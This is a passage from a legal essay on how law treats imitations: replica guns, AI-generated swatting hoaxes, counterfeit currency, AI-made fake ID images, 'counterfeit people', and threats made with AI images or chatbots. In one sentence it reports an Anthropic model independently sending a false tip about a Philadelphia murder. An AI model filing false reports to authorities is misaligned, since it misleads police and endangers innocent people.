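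The judges relied on the magistrates' finding that a pellet fired into someone's face at close range could cause serious injury. The worker could therefore believe that K would hurt him with the gun even if he knew what it was. The case is weak support for punishing someone who points a solid plastic model at a person who knows it can't fire anything. Even then, the defendant might be guilty if he thought the other person believed the model was real.

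### Whether the object, the onlooker or the user decides

In England, whether something is an imitation firearm depends on the object itself. Under sections 16A and 18, having one is a crime only if the user has the required intention. An onlooker's belief is evidence of how the object looked. The case note *Regina v Morris and King* describes the decision in that case as rejecting an objective test, but the judges in *K v DPP* read it as allowing evidence from witnesses in doubtful cases, with the court still making an objective judgment.

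The Ninth Circuit gave more weight to onlookers' perceptions, asking whether the weapon appeared genuine to people at the scene or to those responding to the crime. The robber's accomplice had testified that they did not want to frighten anyone with it, but the court did not ask whether the robber had that intent.

The two approaches usually lead to the same result, but they could differ over a crude replica that fools only a terrified cashier. An English jury could decide that it never looked like a firearm. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning favours conviction because it allows for what frightened people notice. That reasoning would also apply to fingers held inside a jacket to imitate a gun, which can cause all three harms the court listed, but an American prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that a hand is a "weapon or device".

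### False emergencies made with AI

A false report can also bring armed police to a place where there is no gun. In August 2026 the FBI described swatting as making hoax reports of an immediate threat to life to send a large police response to an unsuspecting person or place. It warned that swatting wastes resources, distracts emergency workers and may lead to injuries or deaths. In 2017 police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed an unarmed man after a hoax phone call about a killing and hostages.

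AI can produce fake evidence of a crime. In December 2025, the owner of a restaurant in Elyria, Ohio, told a dispatcher that he was watching a robbery on camera. According to News 5 Cleveland's *Elyria Police responded to a reported restaurant robbery* (2025), one employee had made a picture with ChatGPT and another had sent it to the owner. It appeared to show the restaurant's surveillance monitor, with masked people directing a cashier to hand over money. Every officer on shift responded and found customers eating. Prosecutors charged both employees with felonies, including swatting.

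A similar picture alarmed a husband in Maryland two months earlier. NewsNation's *Woman charged after using AI image in false police report* reports that his wife sent him a photo of an unknown man on their couch and said the man had forced his way in. The husband called the police and, according to court documents cited by TechSpot, sped home through intersections. His frightened driving put people in danger before any officer's response could.

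Cloned voices can have the same effect. In November 2025 a scammer called a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, from what looked like her mother's number and said someone was threatening her mother with a gun. The woman heard a voice like her mother's in the background. Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025) describes how officers tracked the phone, saw it move and made a high-risk stop of a car whose driver had nothing to do with the call. The mother was safe.

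It is hard to say how common such cases are. Diaz (2026), in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, reports that swatters increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) covers a survey of 766 people who work in or with American emergency communications, 641 of whom reported at least one swatting incident in the previous year. The survey also recorded 262 reports of AI-generated voices. But call-takers identified those voices by a robotic tone, flat delivery or odd phrasing, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes and mistaken some human callers reading from a script for AI.

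### What hoax laws punish

The main federal hoax offence is section 1038 of the criminal code (U.S. Code, 2011). It applies to any conduct intended to convey false or misleading information about certain serious crimes, including those involving explosives, firearms, biological and chemical weapons, and terrorism. The circumstances must be such that someone could reasonably believe the information. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 20 if serious injury results and life if someone dies. The court must also order a convicted defendant to repay the cost of the emergency response. The longer sentences and the repayment correspond to two of the harms in *Martinez-Jimenez*, the risk of shooting and the costlier response.

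Nobody has to believe the hoax for the offence to be complete. The table compares the rules on the three possible tests.

| Offence | The object or message | Must anyone believe it? | What the user must intend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed bank robbery with a toy (US, Ninth Circuit) | A displayed imitation that appears genuine | It must appear genuine to people at the scene or responding | To commit the robbery, but not to frighten people with the toy |
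| Imitation firearm, section 16A (England) | A thing that looks like a firearm | No | To make someone believe unlawful violence will follow |
| Hoax, section 1038 (US) | False information that someone could reasonably believe | No | To convey the false information |

Ordinary robbery and burglary are not on the federal list, so the employees in Elyria faced state charges. WCPO's *'Very concerning TikTok trend'* reports that Ohio made swatting a felony in 2023 and that officers in Brown County caught two juveniles who had used AI to report false home invasions. Federal cases are rare. TRAC's *False information and hoaxes* lists 18 federal prosecutions and four convictions under section 1038 in the fiscal year to March 2026.

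The scammers in Lawrence probably wanted money and not a police response, but section 1038 does not require an intent to bring the police. Their call might qualify if the supposed gun crime was one the section lists. The required intent is harder to find when an AI model sends the false report itself, as an Anthropic model did with a tip about a Philadelphia murder, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

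England has no single equivalent. Under section 51 of the Criminal Law Act 1977, which covers bomb hoaxes, it is an offence to leave an object somewhere intending others to believe it will explode, and a similar offence to knowingly give false information that a bomb is present. For other invented crimes, section 5 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 punishes anyone who wastes police time by knowingly making a false report to any person. Because the report need not be made to the police, the section could cover an employee who sends a fake picture to an employer, who then calls them.

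### Whether the imitation has to be at the scene

One objection is that a robber has the replica gun in hand during the robbery, while a generated picture of a robbery may be on a phone many miles from the shop. The gun cases give this objection some support. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that having the toy during the robbery showed an apparent ability to commit an assault, and that it may have given Martinez-Jimenez the confidence to go ahead. Neither point applies to someone who sends a file from home. A phone displaying a picture of a gun doesn't look like a gun, so the Firearms Act doesn't cover the file either.

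A remote hoax can still cause the other harms. The Ninth Circuit's rule covers an imitation that appears genuine to the people responding to the crime, who may know of it only from a radio message. A toy in a bank and a picture sent to a restaurant owner can both make officers prepare for a danger that does not exist. The remote hoax can also be worse for bystanders, because a distant caller does not share the risk that the police will shoot, as a robber with a toy does. That risk falls entirely on whoever is at the address or, as in Lawrence, in the car.

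Some people show a fake video to its target in person, as they might a replica gun. In March 2026 a man approached a deputy in a shop in Lake Mary, Florida, and allegedly showed him a video of people getting into the deputy's patrol car. True Crime News' *Man arrested for creating deepfake video to prank cop* (2026) reports that the deputy went outside and found the car undisturbed, and that investigators concluded AI had generated the video.

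The more important difference is that a gun alarms people on sight, while a file usually does so only when a message accompanies it. The Elyria picture would have alarmed nobody in a film-maker's folder. It became dangerous when an employee sent it to the owner as news from the restaurant. The person who receives a file may also have time to check it, as the deputy did, whereas a bank guard facing a gun may have only seconds. Both differences are reasons to punish the false report rather than possession of the picture. A ban on realistic pictures of robberies would go further than English gun law, which allows an adult to keep an ordinary toy pistol at home.

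## The view that an imitation may be punished if it works like the original: money and documents

A fake banknote does harm by making people trust genuine notes less. A shopkeeper accepts a £20 note from a stranger because almost all such notes are genuine. Once enough fakes are in circulation, she has to check every note or turn away some genuine ones, so the fakes also harm people who never handled one. Legislatures rely on this loss of trust in a whole class of objects to justify punishing the maker before anyone has lost money.

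In England, the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 sets a maximum of ten years in prison for making a counterfeit note intending that someone will pass it as genuine. Making one without that intention can still lead to up to two years, unless the maker has lawful authority or excuse. The fake must be "reasonably capable of passing" for a real note, which excludes toy money.

American law went further during the Civil War. Stapel (1995), in *Money Talks*, recounts that by 1864 Congress had banned every print or photograph in the likeness of the currency, whatever its purpose. Congress had authorised paper money in 1862 because gold and silver were short, and had issued $450 million of it by the end of the war. Counterfeit notes threatened to add to inflation, and they were harder to trace to their source because the new notes looked the same everywhere, unlike those of the state banks.

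### Pictures of money in a magazine

In February 1981 the cover of *Sports Illustrated* showed a colour picture of $100 bills pouring into a basketball hoop, for a story about players who had taken bribes to fix games. An agent of the Secret Service, which enforces the counterfeiting laws, told the publisher, Time, that the cover was illegal and that the Service would have to seize the printing plates, and Time sued.

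By then Congress had relaxed the ban. Publishers could print pictures of currency for "philatelic, numismatic, educational, historical, or newsworthy purposes". The pictures had to be in black and white and either less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the size of the real note, and publishers had to destroy the negatives and plates afterwards.

In *Regan v. Time* (1984), eight of the nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the list of approved purposes was unconstitutional. The list discriminated by content, because an official has to judge a picture's message to decide whether it is newsworthy or educational. The Court upheld the size and colour limits by five votes to four. Justice Byron White, writing for four of the five, said that officials can enforce those limits without judging the message, and that the limits did not stop Time from saying whatever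 it wanted about money.

White thought the size limit was plainly reasonable because it keeps a picture from deceiving someone who is not paying attention. Time objected that the colour limit also banned pictures that could fool nobody. White replied that colour printing required several negatives and plates, which a counterfeiter could obtain and alter, and which gave anyone caught with them a ready excuse. He added that the government did not have to choose the least restrictive rule, so it did not matter that some of the banned pictures were useless to criminals.

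This explains how the decision can be consistent with *Ashcroft*. A magazine that can't print a banknote at full size can print it at half size and make the same point, but the 1996 ban on virtual CSAM left no lawful version of the realistic picture. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in part, thought even the rules on money suppressed a good deal of legitimate expression and added little to the many other laws against counterfeiting. Stapel goes further and argues that the size and colour limits depend on content, since they apply only to pictures of money.

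White's argument about negatives is outdated, and the Treasury no longer insists on black and white. A 1996 regulation allows one-sided colour pictures within the size limits if the maker destroys the materials, including digital files, after their final use. A size limit also means little for an image on a screen, which has no fixed dimensions. The offence Congress added in 2001 for digital images of currency requires an intent to defraud, so an AI-generated picture of a $100 bill is not criminal under that provision just because it looks real.

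### The artist who spent drawings of money

J. S. G. Boggs, an American artist, drew banknotes and tried to spend them. According to Stapel, his drawings of dollars differed slightly from the real bills and had a green thumbprint on the back instead of printing. He told merchants the drawings were art, offered them at face value for goods or a hotel room, and asked for change in real money. About one in ten merchants accepted. Some profited, because collectors would pay far more than face value. Boggs insisted that nobody who took a drawing had ever felt cheated.

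An English jury acquitted Boggs in 1987 over drawings of British notes, and an Australian court did the same two years later. He never faced trial in the United States, but he lost in court there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Boggs v. Summers*, a brief opposing his last appeal, describes two seizures. In 1991 he tried to use a $100 drawing at a K-Mart in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and after what he called hours of tense negotiation he handed 15 of his bills to a Secret Service agent. In 1992 agents learned that he had printed another $1 million in bills to spend around Pittsburgh, and they searched his home and studio with a warrant.

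Boggs sued for the return of his work, arguing that he had no intent to defraud. The district judge held that the statutes did not require such intent. The bills were in colour and the same size as real money, outside the limits that the Supreme Court had upheld in *Regan*, and the judge concluded that they had the likeness of genuine currency. That made them contraband, which is illegal merely to possess, and the government compared them to heroin. A court will not return contraband even if the police were wrong to take it. The appeals court affirmed the decision in 1998. It declined to examine the bills itself because Boggs had raised the point too late, though one judge would have examined them anyway.

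The result is hard to defend on the harm view, because Boggs told every customer what his bills were, and a one-sided bill with a thumbprint on it is a poor tool for fraud. The best answer is that later recipients may not hear the explanation. A merchant who accepts a bill knows what it is, but a thief who steals it from the till could fold it among real notes and pay a taxi driver with it in the dark. Nobody showed that this had happened, but the rule against full-size likenesses exists so that the government can act before it does. The rule would be much less useful if each artist could seek an exception by proving good faith.

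### Documents that lie about themselves

Under the 1981 Act, forgery in English law means making a "false instrument" with the intention that somebody will accept it as genuine and, as a result, act to their own or another person's disadvantage. Section 9 lists the ways an instrument can be false. It may purport to come from someone who did not make or authorise it, or from a person who never existed, or it may purport to have been made on a date, at a place or "otherwise in circumstances" that are untrue. Lawyers sum this up by saying a forged document must tell a lie about itself. A job applicant who invents a degree in a letter signed with their own name has not forged the letter, but they would commit forgery if they printed a degree certificate to support the claim.

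The line between a forged document and a genuine one can be fine. In *R v More* (1987), a man stole a cheque, opened a building society account in the payee's name, and signed that name on a form to withdraw the money. The House of Lords quashed his conviction for forgery because the form purported to come from the person who had opened the account, and it did. But in *R v Donnelly* (1984), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a jeweller's manager who had signed a valuation of jewellery that did not exist. Although he had written the valuation himself, it was false because it implied that he had examined jewellery before writing it.

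*Donnelly* could matter for AI-generated images. A photograph of a dented car sent to an insurer implies that someone pointed a camera at that car, so a prosecutor could argue that a generated image is false about how it was made. The Act's definition of an instrument includes a disc, tape or other device that stores information. The Act also treats fooling a machine like fooling a person, so it makes no difference if software handles the claim. A court would still have to accept that an image without words "purports" anything about how it was made.

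The law treats marks on goods in a similar way. *R v Johnstone* (2003) concerned a man who sold unauthorised recordings of concerts, including some by Bon Jovi, whose name is a registered trade mark. The House of Lords held that putting such a mark on goods is an offence only if the seller uses it to indicate which business the goods come from. If a performer's name on a disc indicates only who is singing, the mark is not counterfeit, though the disc may infringe other rights. By the same reasoning, a singer's name on an AI-generated song would be counterfeit if buyers took it to show who had released the song. Whether the voice resembled the singer's would not settle that question.

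### OnlyFake and the photograph of a card that never existed

The largest AI-related case on false documents so far concerns OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of identity documents. Its creator, a Ukrainian named Yurii Nazarenko, began by editing passport scans by hand, and each one could take a week. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) describes how he moved on to templates, then built a site that filled them in automatically, and added generative AI once it became widely available.

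The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* says that customers generated at least 10,000 images between about 2021 and 2024. They could choose driver's licences from all fifty states, American passports and Social Security cards, and passports from about 56 other countries. The usual price was $15, with discounts on packages of up to 1,000. Customers could also make the picture look like a scan or a snapshot of a document lying on a table.

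Romania extradited Nazarenko in September 2025. On 26 February 2026 he pleaded guilty in Manhattan to one count of "conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents, authentication features, and information", which carried a maximum sentence of 15 years, and he agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that at his sentencing in June the judge decided the year he had already spent in custody was enough. Immigration officers then detained him, and by November he was free and living in Asia.

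OnlyFake made pictures of identification cards, not the cards themselves, and there was usually no genuine card to copy, since the name and number might belong to no one. But the federal definition of a false identification document, which the Fifth Circuit (2013) quoted in an appeal by a man named Achaval, does not mention copying. The document must be of a type intended or commonly accepted as identification, and it must appear to be issued by a government when it was not.

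Earlier cases had shown that a false document can be punished even if it does not closely resemble a real one. Richard Jaensch ordered a card describing him as a diplomat from a Florida company and used it successfully for several years, Judge Wynn wrote for the Fourth Circuit in 2011. According to *Producing False ID Convicion Affirmed* (2012), a post on a blog about that court, a State Department expert testified that "almost everything" about the card was wrong. The court still upheld his conviction. In *United States v. Fuller*, Tashima (2008) held for the Ninth Circuit that prosecutors bringing a related possession charge did not have to prove that the document seemed to come from a real agency.

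Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges accept a photograph of a passport when they check a new customer's identity online, although a border officer would not. For that purpose, the image file serves the same function as the physical document. The snapshot option made the file more convincing by imitating a record of somebody holding a passport as well as the passport itself. A bank asks for a photograph as evidence that the customer has the document in front of them, and the carpet or table in the background supplied that evidence.

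This reading is sensible, but Nazarenko's plea meant that no court had to test it. A defendant could argue that a "document" is the card, and that a picture of it is only a depiction. The count also covered more than documents, so the plea does not settle the point. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.2 Fraud in Connection with Identification Documents*, gives some support for a broad reading. It notes that an authentication feature need not be a physical thing and that a PIN has qualified. Prosecutors had also used the same theory before, in a case that did not involve AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Mohsin Raza* (2020) charges two men in Pakistan whose business allegedly sold digital images of false identity documents from more than 200 countries and territories.

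Either way, the offence of producing a false document is complete before a customer uses it to open an account, and deceiving a bank is a separate crime. OnlyFake is a strong case for punishing that early. As Cox observes, if anyone can buy a convincing photograph for a few dollars, a bank has less reason to believe any photograph, including those from honest customers who have no other way to prove who they are.

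### Dennett's counterfeit people

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to extend the law of counterfeiting from banknotes to people. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He argued that societies have always punished counterfeiters severely because fake money destroys trust, and that fake people would destroy trust in conversation and, eventually, democracy. He wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and "passing along" ones made by others. He also wanted manufacturers to build in a watermark like the pattern that protects most banknotes, with "horrific penalties" for anyone who removed it.

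Part of his premise has held up well. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) found that publicly available models can pass for a person in a short conversation. The study did not measure any loss of trust, which it presents as a possible consequence. *Unsettled Law* (2024) asks whether the law should allow a claim for this kind of slow damage when there is "no single, concrete harm". Counterfeiting law already does so for money.

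Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, doubts Dennett's account of the history. He argues that fake money mainly hurt the ruler, who needed control of the coinage to raise taxes and pay salaries, and that it sometimes helped trade when real coins were scarce. Tim Worstall, commenting on the essay, distinguished two offences that Dennett had treated as one. Making coins of base metal cheats whoever accepts them, while making coins of good metal at an unofficial mint cheats only the king, who loses the minting fee. On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the legal philosopher John Danaher builds on this distinction and suspects that educated people fear counterfeit people partly because AI threatens their own advantages. That may be true of some of them, but it does not show that Dennett was wrong about trust.

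A more serious difficulty is that people, unlike passports, have no issuer. A court can tell whether a passport is genuine by finding out whether the passport office issued it, but it has no such test for an invented woman on a dating site, who copies no one in particular. *Jaensch* and *Fuller* show that American law does not require a real agency or an accurate original, but in both cases the card still had to look as if it had a government's authority. A chatbot that passes for human does not claim that kind of authority.

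Dennett could reply that a counterfeit person exploits the trust that strangers give each other by default, and that people can damage this trust without forging anyone's signature. That is a fair account of the harm, but it doesn't provide a workable definition of the offence. If the law applied the banknote test and banned anything reasonably capable of passing for real, many ordinary chatbots would already be illegal. If intent were irrelevant, as it was for Boggs, a company would be guilty even if it told every user that they were talking to a machine. Schliesser adds that fear of deception can lead governments to overreact, and that constant checks on who is human may also weaken trust.

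Copying a particular person's voice is closer to forgery, because that person can say whether the words are theirs. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) argues that people have a right to be the only source of any performance presented as their own, much as a mint is the only lawful source of coins. But this right protects the person copied, not public confidence in voices. Under English forgery law, a cloned voice on a live call is probably not an instrument, though a saved voice message might be, because the House of Lords held in *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988) that a password which a computer kept only for a moment was not "recorded or stored".

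Prosecutors need such arguments less when money changes hands. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes a Florida man who used AI to mimic a popular streamer's voice and took about $260,000 in cryptocurrency from investors. He was sentenced for the fraud, and the voice was one of the means he used.

The money analogy fits best where being a person gives someone a right, as in voting or signing a petition. In these cases there is often an authority, such as an electoral register. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes creating one for the internet. A government or other trusted body would issue each person a digital credential that proves they are human without revealing who they are. Forging a credential would be much like forging a passport, and the law could punish it without deciding whether a chatbot is too much like a person.

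## The view that the speaker's meaning decides: threats and fiction

To identify a threat, a court must ask what the speaker meant, a question it can skip when deciding whether a passport is forged. "You'll be dead by Friday" may be a crime in a note that a man pushes under his former wife's door, a joke between students before an exam, or a line in a thriller. People who think the speaker's meaning decides whether words are a threat would punish only the man who left the note.

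Whether he plans to kill her makes no difference, because the note frightens her either way. A harder question is whether he must want to frighten her or need only know that he might. The U.S. Supreme Court did not answer it until 2023.

### A draft protester and two crosses

At a rally in Washington in 1966, 18-year-old Robert Watts told a discussion group that he had received his draft classification and would not go. If the army ever made him carry a rifle, he said, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. His listeners laughed. A jury convicted him of threatening the President, but in *Watts v. United States* (1969) the Supreme Court called the remark political hyperbole and ordered an acquittal. It relied on the political setting, the listeners' laughter, and Watts's use of a condition he said he would never meet.

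*Virginia v. Black* (2003) concerned an act that threatens without words. In 1998 two men tried to burn a cross in a Black neighbour's yard. A few months later Barry Black led a Ku Klux Klan rally in a field, with the owner's permission, and the group burned a cross there. Virginia law banned burning a cross with intent to intimidate and let juries infer that intent from the burning itself.

The Court held that a state may ban cross burning that is meant to intimidate, but it rejected the inference that burning a cross is enough to show that intent. Justice O'Connor pointed out that Klan members also burn crosses to show shared belief, and that filmmakers burned one in *Mississippi Burning*. The prosecution therefore has to prove that the person who burned a particular cross meant to intimidate. The Court also said that a person can make a true threat without intending to carry it out.

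### What recklessness requires after Counterman

After his wife left him, Anthony Elonis posted violent lyrics on Facebook under a rap name. According to Drexel University's *Elonis v. United States (2015)*, he wrote about wanting her "head on a stick", shooting up a kindergarten class and killing an FBI agent. He called some of the lyrics fictitious and compared himself to the rapper Eminem. After his wife obtained a protection order, he asked in another post whether the order was thick enough to stop a bullet.

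At Elonis's trial, the judge told the jury to ask whether a reasonable person would foresee that readers would take his posts as threats. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Elonis v. U.S.* (2015) that this was only a negligence standard and that the federal threats statute requires more. It did not decide whether recklessness would satisfy the statute or what the First Amendment requires. The appeals court still upheld his conviction the following year because it found overwhelming evidence that he knew people would take the posts as threats.

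The Supreme Court answered the constitutional question in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. In one, he wrote, "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." She stopped walking alone and cancelled some of her performances. The Court set aside the Colorado courts' judgment by seven votes to two because they had asked only how a reasonable person would view the messages.

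In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Elena Kagan separated two things the prosecution must prove:

1. The statement, judged by its content and context, is a serious expression of an intent to commit unlawful violence.
2. The speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that people would take his words as a threat of violence.

The prosecution does not have to prove that the speaker wanted to frighten anyone or knew that he would. But a speaker who never noticed the risk is not reckless, however obvious it was to others. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* describes a reckless speaker as "aware that others could regard his statements as threatening violence". Because almost any violent lyric could alarm somebody, a bare possibility is not enough. The risk has to be substantial and, in the usual definition of recklessness, which Kagan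 quotes, unjustifiable.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor accepted recklessness as the standard for stalking cases like Counterman's but objected to it as a general rule. She feared that a high school student could go to prison for sending someone violent song lyrics. A student who did not realise the lyrics might be taken as a threat would have a defence under Kagan's rule, but jurors who find the risk obvious may not believe him.

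English law now has a similar rule. Section 181 of the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm, if the sender intends someone who encounters it to fear that the threat will be carried out, or is reckless about causing that fear.

### Stories, fantasies, a rap and a tweet

In 1995 federal prosecutors charged Abraham Alkhabaz, a University of Michigan student who wrote as Jake Baker. He had posted a story about the torture and murder of a woman, named after a classmate, to an online group for sexual fiction. He had also exchanged emails with a man in Canada about their wish to harm women and girls. The final indictment left out the story and relied on the emails.

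The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in 1997. Two of the three judges held that a message is a threat only if a reasonable person would see it as an attempt to achieve something through intimidation. Alkhabaz and his correspondent were sharing fantasies with each other in private emails. The classmate's name made the story far more disturbing, but he had sent her nothing. The test fails to cover someone who terrifies another person without wanting anything in return.

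Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, talked with people on a fetish website about kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew, including his wife. He stated in his profile that everything he wrote there was fantasy. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to kidnap, so they had to prove that he had really agreed to do it. They had some evidence from outside the chats: Valle had looked up one woman in a police database, searched online for ways to subdue a victim, and met another woman for a meal.

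A jury convicted Valle, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Second Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one in 2015. Valle had invented important details, such as a soundproof basement, and had kept the women's addresses from the other users. The dates he and the others set for kidnappings passed without anyone mentioning them. The prosecution also accepted that his chats with 21 other people were fantasy, and those were hard to tell apart from the chats with three people that it called real.

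In *Commonwealth v. Knox* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld convictions for threats and witness intimidation over a rap song. In it, Jamal Knox and a friend named two Pittsburgh police officers who were due to testify against them. The lyrics mentioned when the officers' shifts ended and described killing them, and the video included photographs of the two rappers pretending to fire guns. Somebody else posted the video on YouTube, but the courts found that Knox either meant it to reach the officers or knew that it would. The judges accepted that listeners should not take all violent rap literally.

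The English case concerns Paul Chambers, who was due to fly from Robin Hood Airport in Yorkshire when a snowstorm closed it in January 2010. He told his roughly 600 Twitter followers that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out or he would blow it "sky high". An airport manager found the post several days later, and the airport's security staff did not consider it a credible threat. The lower courts still convicted Chambers of sending a menacing message.

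The High Court quashed the conviction in *Chambers v DPP* (2012), holding that a message is not menacing unless it would frighten the people likely to see it. Chambers had posted under his own name, to his followers rather than to the airport, and had given the airport more than a week's notice. The court also said that the sender must intend to cause fear or recognise the risk of causing it, which is close to the rule the US Supreme Court adopted in 2023.

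Alkhabaz, Valle and Knox all wrote about real people, but only Knox lost, so using a real name does not by itself defeat a claim of fiction. Valle took the most troubling steps outside his fantasy and still won. Such steps are evidence that someone plans to act, which matters more for conspiracy than for threats. Knox's song reached the officers and appeared when he had an obvious reason to want them silent. It also mentioned their shift times, which added little to the song but showed the officers that somebody had been watching them.

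James Burger has used a similar defence in Texas over messages on the gaming platform Roblox. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Post-Hearing Supplement in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Indictment* quotes one from January 2025 that gives a date in the Islamic calendar for "a grievous wound" to Christians at a music festival. Burger argued that he was playing a character, though the message referred to things that also exist outside the game: a date and a music festival. According to Reason (2025), a judge found no "avatar" exception for true threats and left a jury to decide whether Burger was only playing.

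### Generated pictures of a real person's murder

Caitlin Roper works for an Australian group that campaigns against video games glorifying sexual violence. In 2025 people sent her hundreds of harassing posts, some with AI-generated images of her dead. The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, says that some videos showed her in a blue floral dress that she owns and had worn in a newspaper photograph years earlier. X, the social network where most of the abuse appeared, told her repeatedly that posts depicting her violent death did not break its rules. When she posted examples of the abuse, X temporarily locked her account.

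Like Knox's song, the images identified a real person and reached her. Some of the harassers also claimed to have used Grok, the chatbot from X's owner, to find out where Roper and her colleagues lived and which cafés they visited. A prosecutor could use that claim in the same way as Knox's mention of the shift times. Without it, a defendant could more easily say a picture was a cruel joke.

A video can be a threat without looking realistic. In 2023 someone sent the Florida judge Jennifer Johnson a video, probably made with the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which an attacker kills a character who resembles her. eWeek's *AI Deepfakes Create Terrifyingly Realistic Death Threats* (2025) quotes the voiceover: "Judge Johnson, let's bury the hatchet." Nobody would mistake the scene for security footage, but her name and the pun on the weapon make the video hard to call ordinary gameplay.

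In most recent arrests and prosecutions, the images came with other threats or had a clear target. An Ohio man named Strahler pleaded guilty to cyberstalking. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had sent women sexual deepfakes and left voicemails, some threatening rape. The OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Used in Stalking Case Leads to Arrest in Italy* (2025) reports that Italian police arrested a 56-year-old man in December 2025, and links AI-generated videos to months of threats against a woman.

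MyBellinghamNow's *Bellingham student facing felony charge over AI gun threat* reports that a 12-year-old in Washington State admitted making a TikTok post with an AI-generated picture of a gun at a school. The police referred the child to juvenile court. The picture contained no plan to shoot anyone, but a gun inside a named school has an obvious meaning for its pupils. Under *Counterman*, the prosecution also has to show what the child understood about that meaning.

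In Kingston, Michigan, someone used AI and a student's photo to make a threat against a school, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Threat made against Michigan school was generated using AI, officials say*. If the student in such a picture had nothing to do with it, the apparent speaker intended nothing, so the court has to look at what the maker knew. A maker who only wanted to get a classmate into trouble may still have known that the post would terrify the school.

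### When a realistic video contains no statement of intent

A generated murder video may frighten its target more than a typed message while giving her less information about what the sender will do. Pictures have no equivalent of "I will", so the same clip of a woman's death could mean that the sender will kill her, that he wishes someone would, or that he enjoys imagining it.

In threat cases, these differences can decide the outcome. Neda Joudeh commented on Instagram, "I wish someone would in alive him", using slang for killing. The Defender Services Office's *Federal Judge Dismissed Indictment based on social media post* (2026) reports that a Florida judge found this "simply not a threat". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sarasota Woman Found Guilty of Making Threats on TikTok* describes a woman who made a video calling for supporters of President Trump to be shot on sight, in which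 she said "if we all get our guns". A jury convicted her, and a judge sentenced her to 14 months. Joudeh wished that someone else would act, while the Sarasota woman included herself among the people with guns.

A prosecutor who has only a picture must use its context to show what the speaker meant. The prosecution of James Comey, a former FBI director, shows how uncertain this can be even without AI. In May 2025 he posted a photograph of seashells that spelled "86 47". "Eighty-six" is slang for getting rid of something, and Donald Trump is the 47th president. A grand jury indicted Comey on two felony charges nearly a year later, according to Roberts (2026) in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*.

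Comey deleted the post and said he had not known that anyone read the numbers as a call to violence. If that is true, he was not reckless. Prosecutors replied, according to PBS News, that an objective viewer "could read it to mean 'Kill President Trump'". But the post must be a serious expression of intent when read in context, so a possible reading is not enough. Prosecutors also say that Comey's wife texted him a definition of "86" two minutes before he posted. This suggests that he had thought about the slang, but the definition she sent, "to get rid of or refuse service", supports his innocent explanation.

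In June 2026 another federal judge, Randolph Moss, found that a protester's "8647" flag was, on the evidence so far, protected speech and not a true threat, as quoted by the think tank AEI. In *The United States' Response in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Indictment*, the Justice Department argues that the immediate question in Comey's case is who should decide whether the post was a threat. Comey wants the judge to decide before trial, as the Supreme Court did for Watts on appeal. Raw Story's *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027* (2026) reports that in September the judge postponed the trial without having ruled on Comey's motions to dismiss.

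Realism makes the problem harder because it can affect viewers without adding to the message. At a sentencing hearing in Arizona, a woman played an AI video of her dead brother, Christopher Pelkey, speaking words she had written. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that an appeals court said the video carried "undue emotional weight". His sister answered that "Chris' sentiment does not change". Her point also applies to threats, since a lifelike murder scene need not promise violence any more than a crude drawing does.

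However, realism can help to prove recklessness. A sender who has watched a convincing fake video of a woman's murder will struggle to argue that he did not realise it might frighten her. Realism is weaker evidence of obsession than it used to be. Someone who spent weeks making such a scene had clearly been thinking about the victim all that time, but the computer scientist Hany Farid told The New York Times that a single profile picture is now enough to copy a person's appearance.

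Stalking law can deal with some of these cases because it covers repeated unwanted contact as well as threats. Sotomayor thought that prosecuting repeated contact raised fewer free speech concerns. But stalking law works less well against a crowd, in which each person may send only one picture. England also has section 127 of the Communications Act 2003, under which Chambers was prosecuted. It also covers "grossly offensive" messages, so a prosecutor might use it against a murder video that contains no threat.

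### Threats that a chatbot wrote

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter that will scare his landlord into returning a deposit, and sends the letter without reading it. The letter threatens to burn down the landlord's house. The chatbot has no plan to burn anything, and the tenant may not know about the threat. If he had read the letter before sending it, it would not matter that the chatbot wrote it, just as it would not matter if he had copied the threat from a film.

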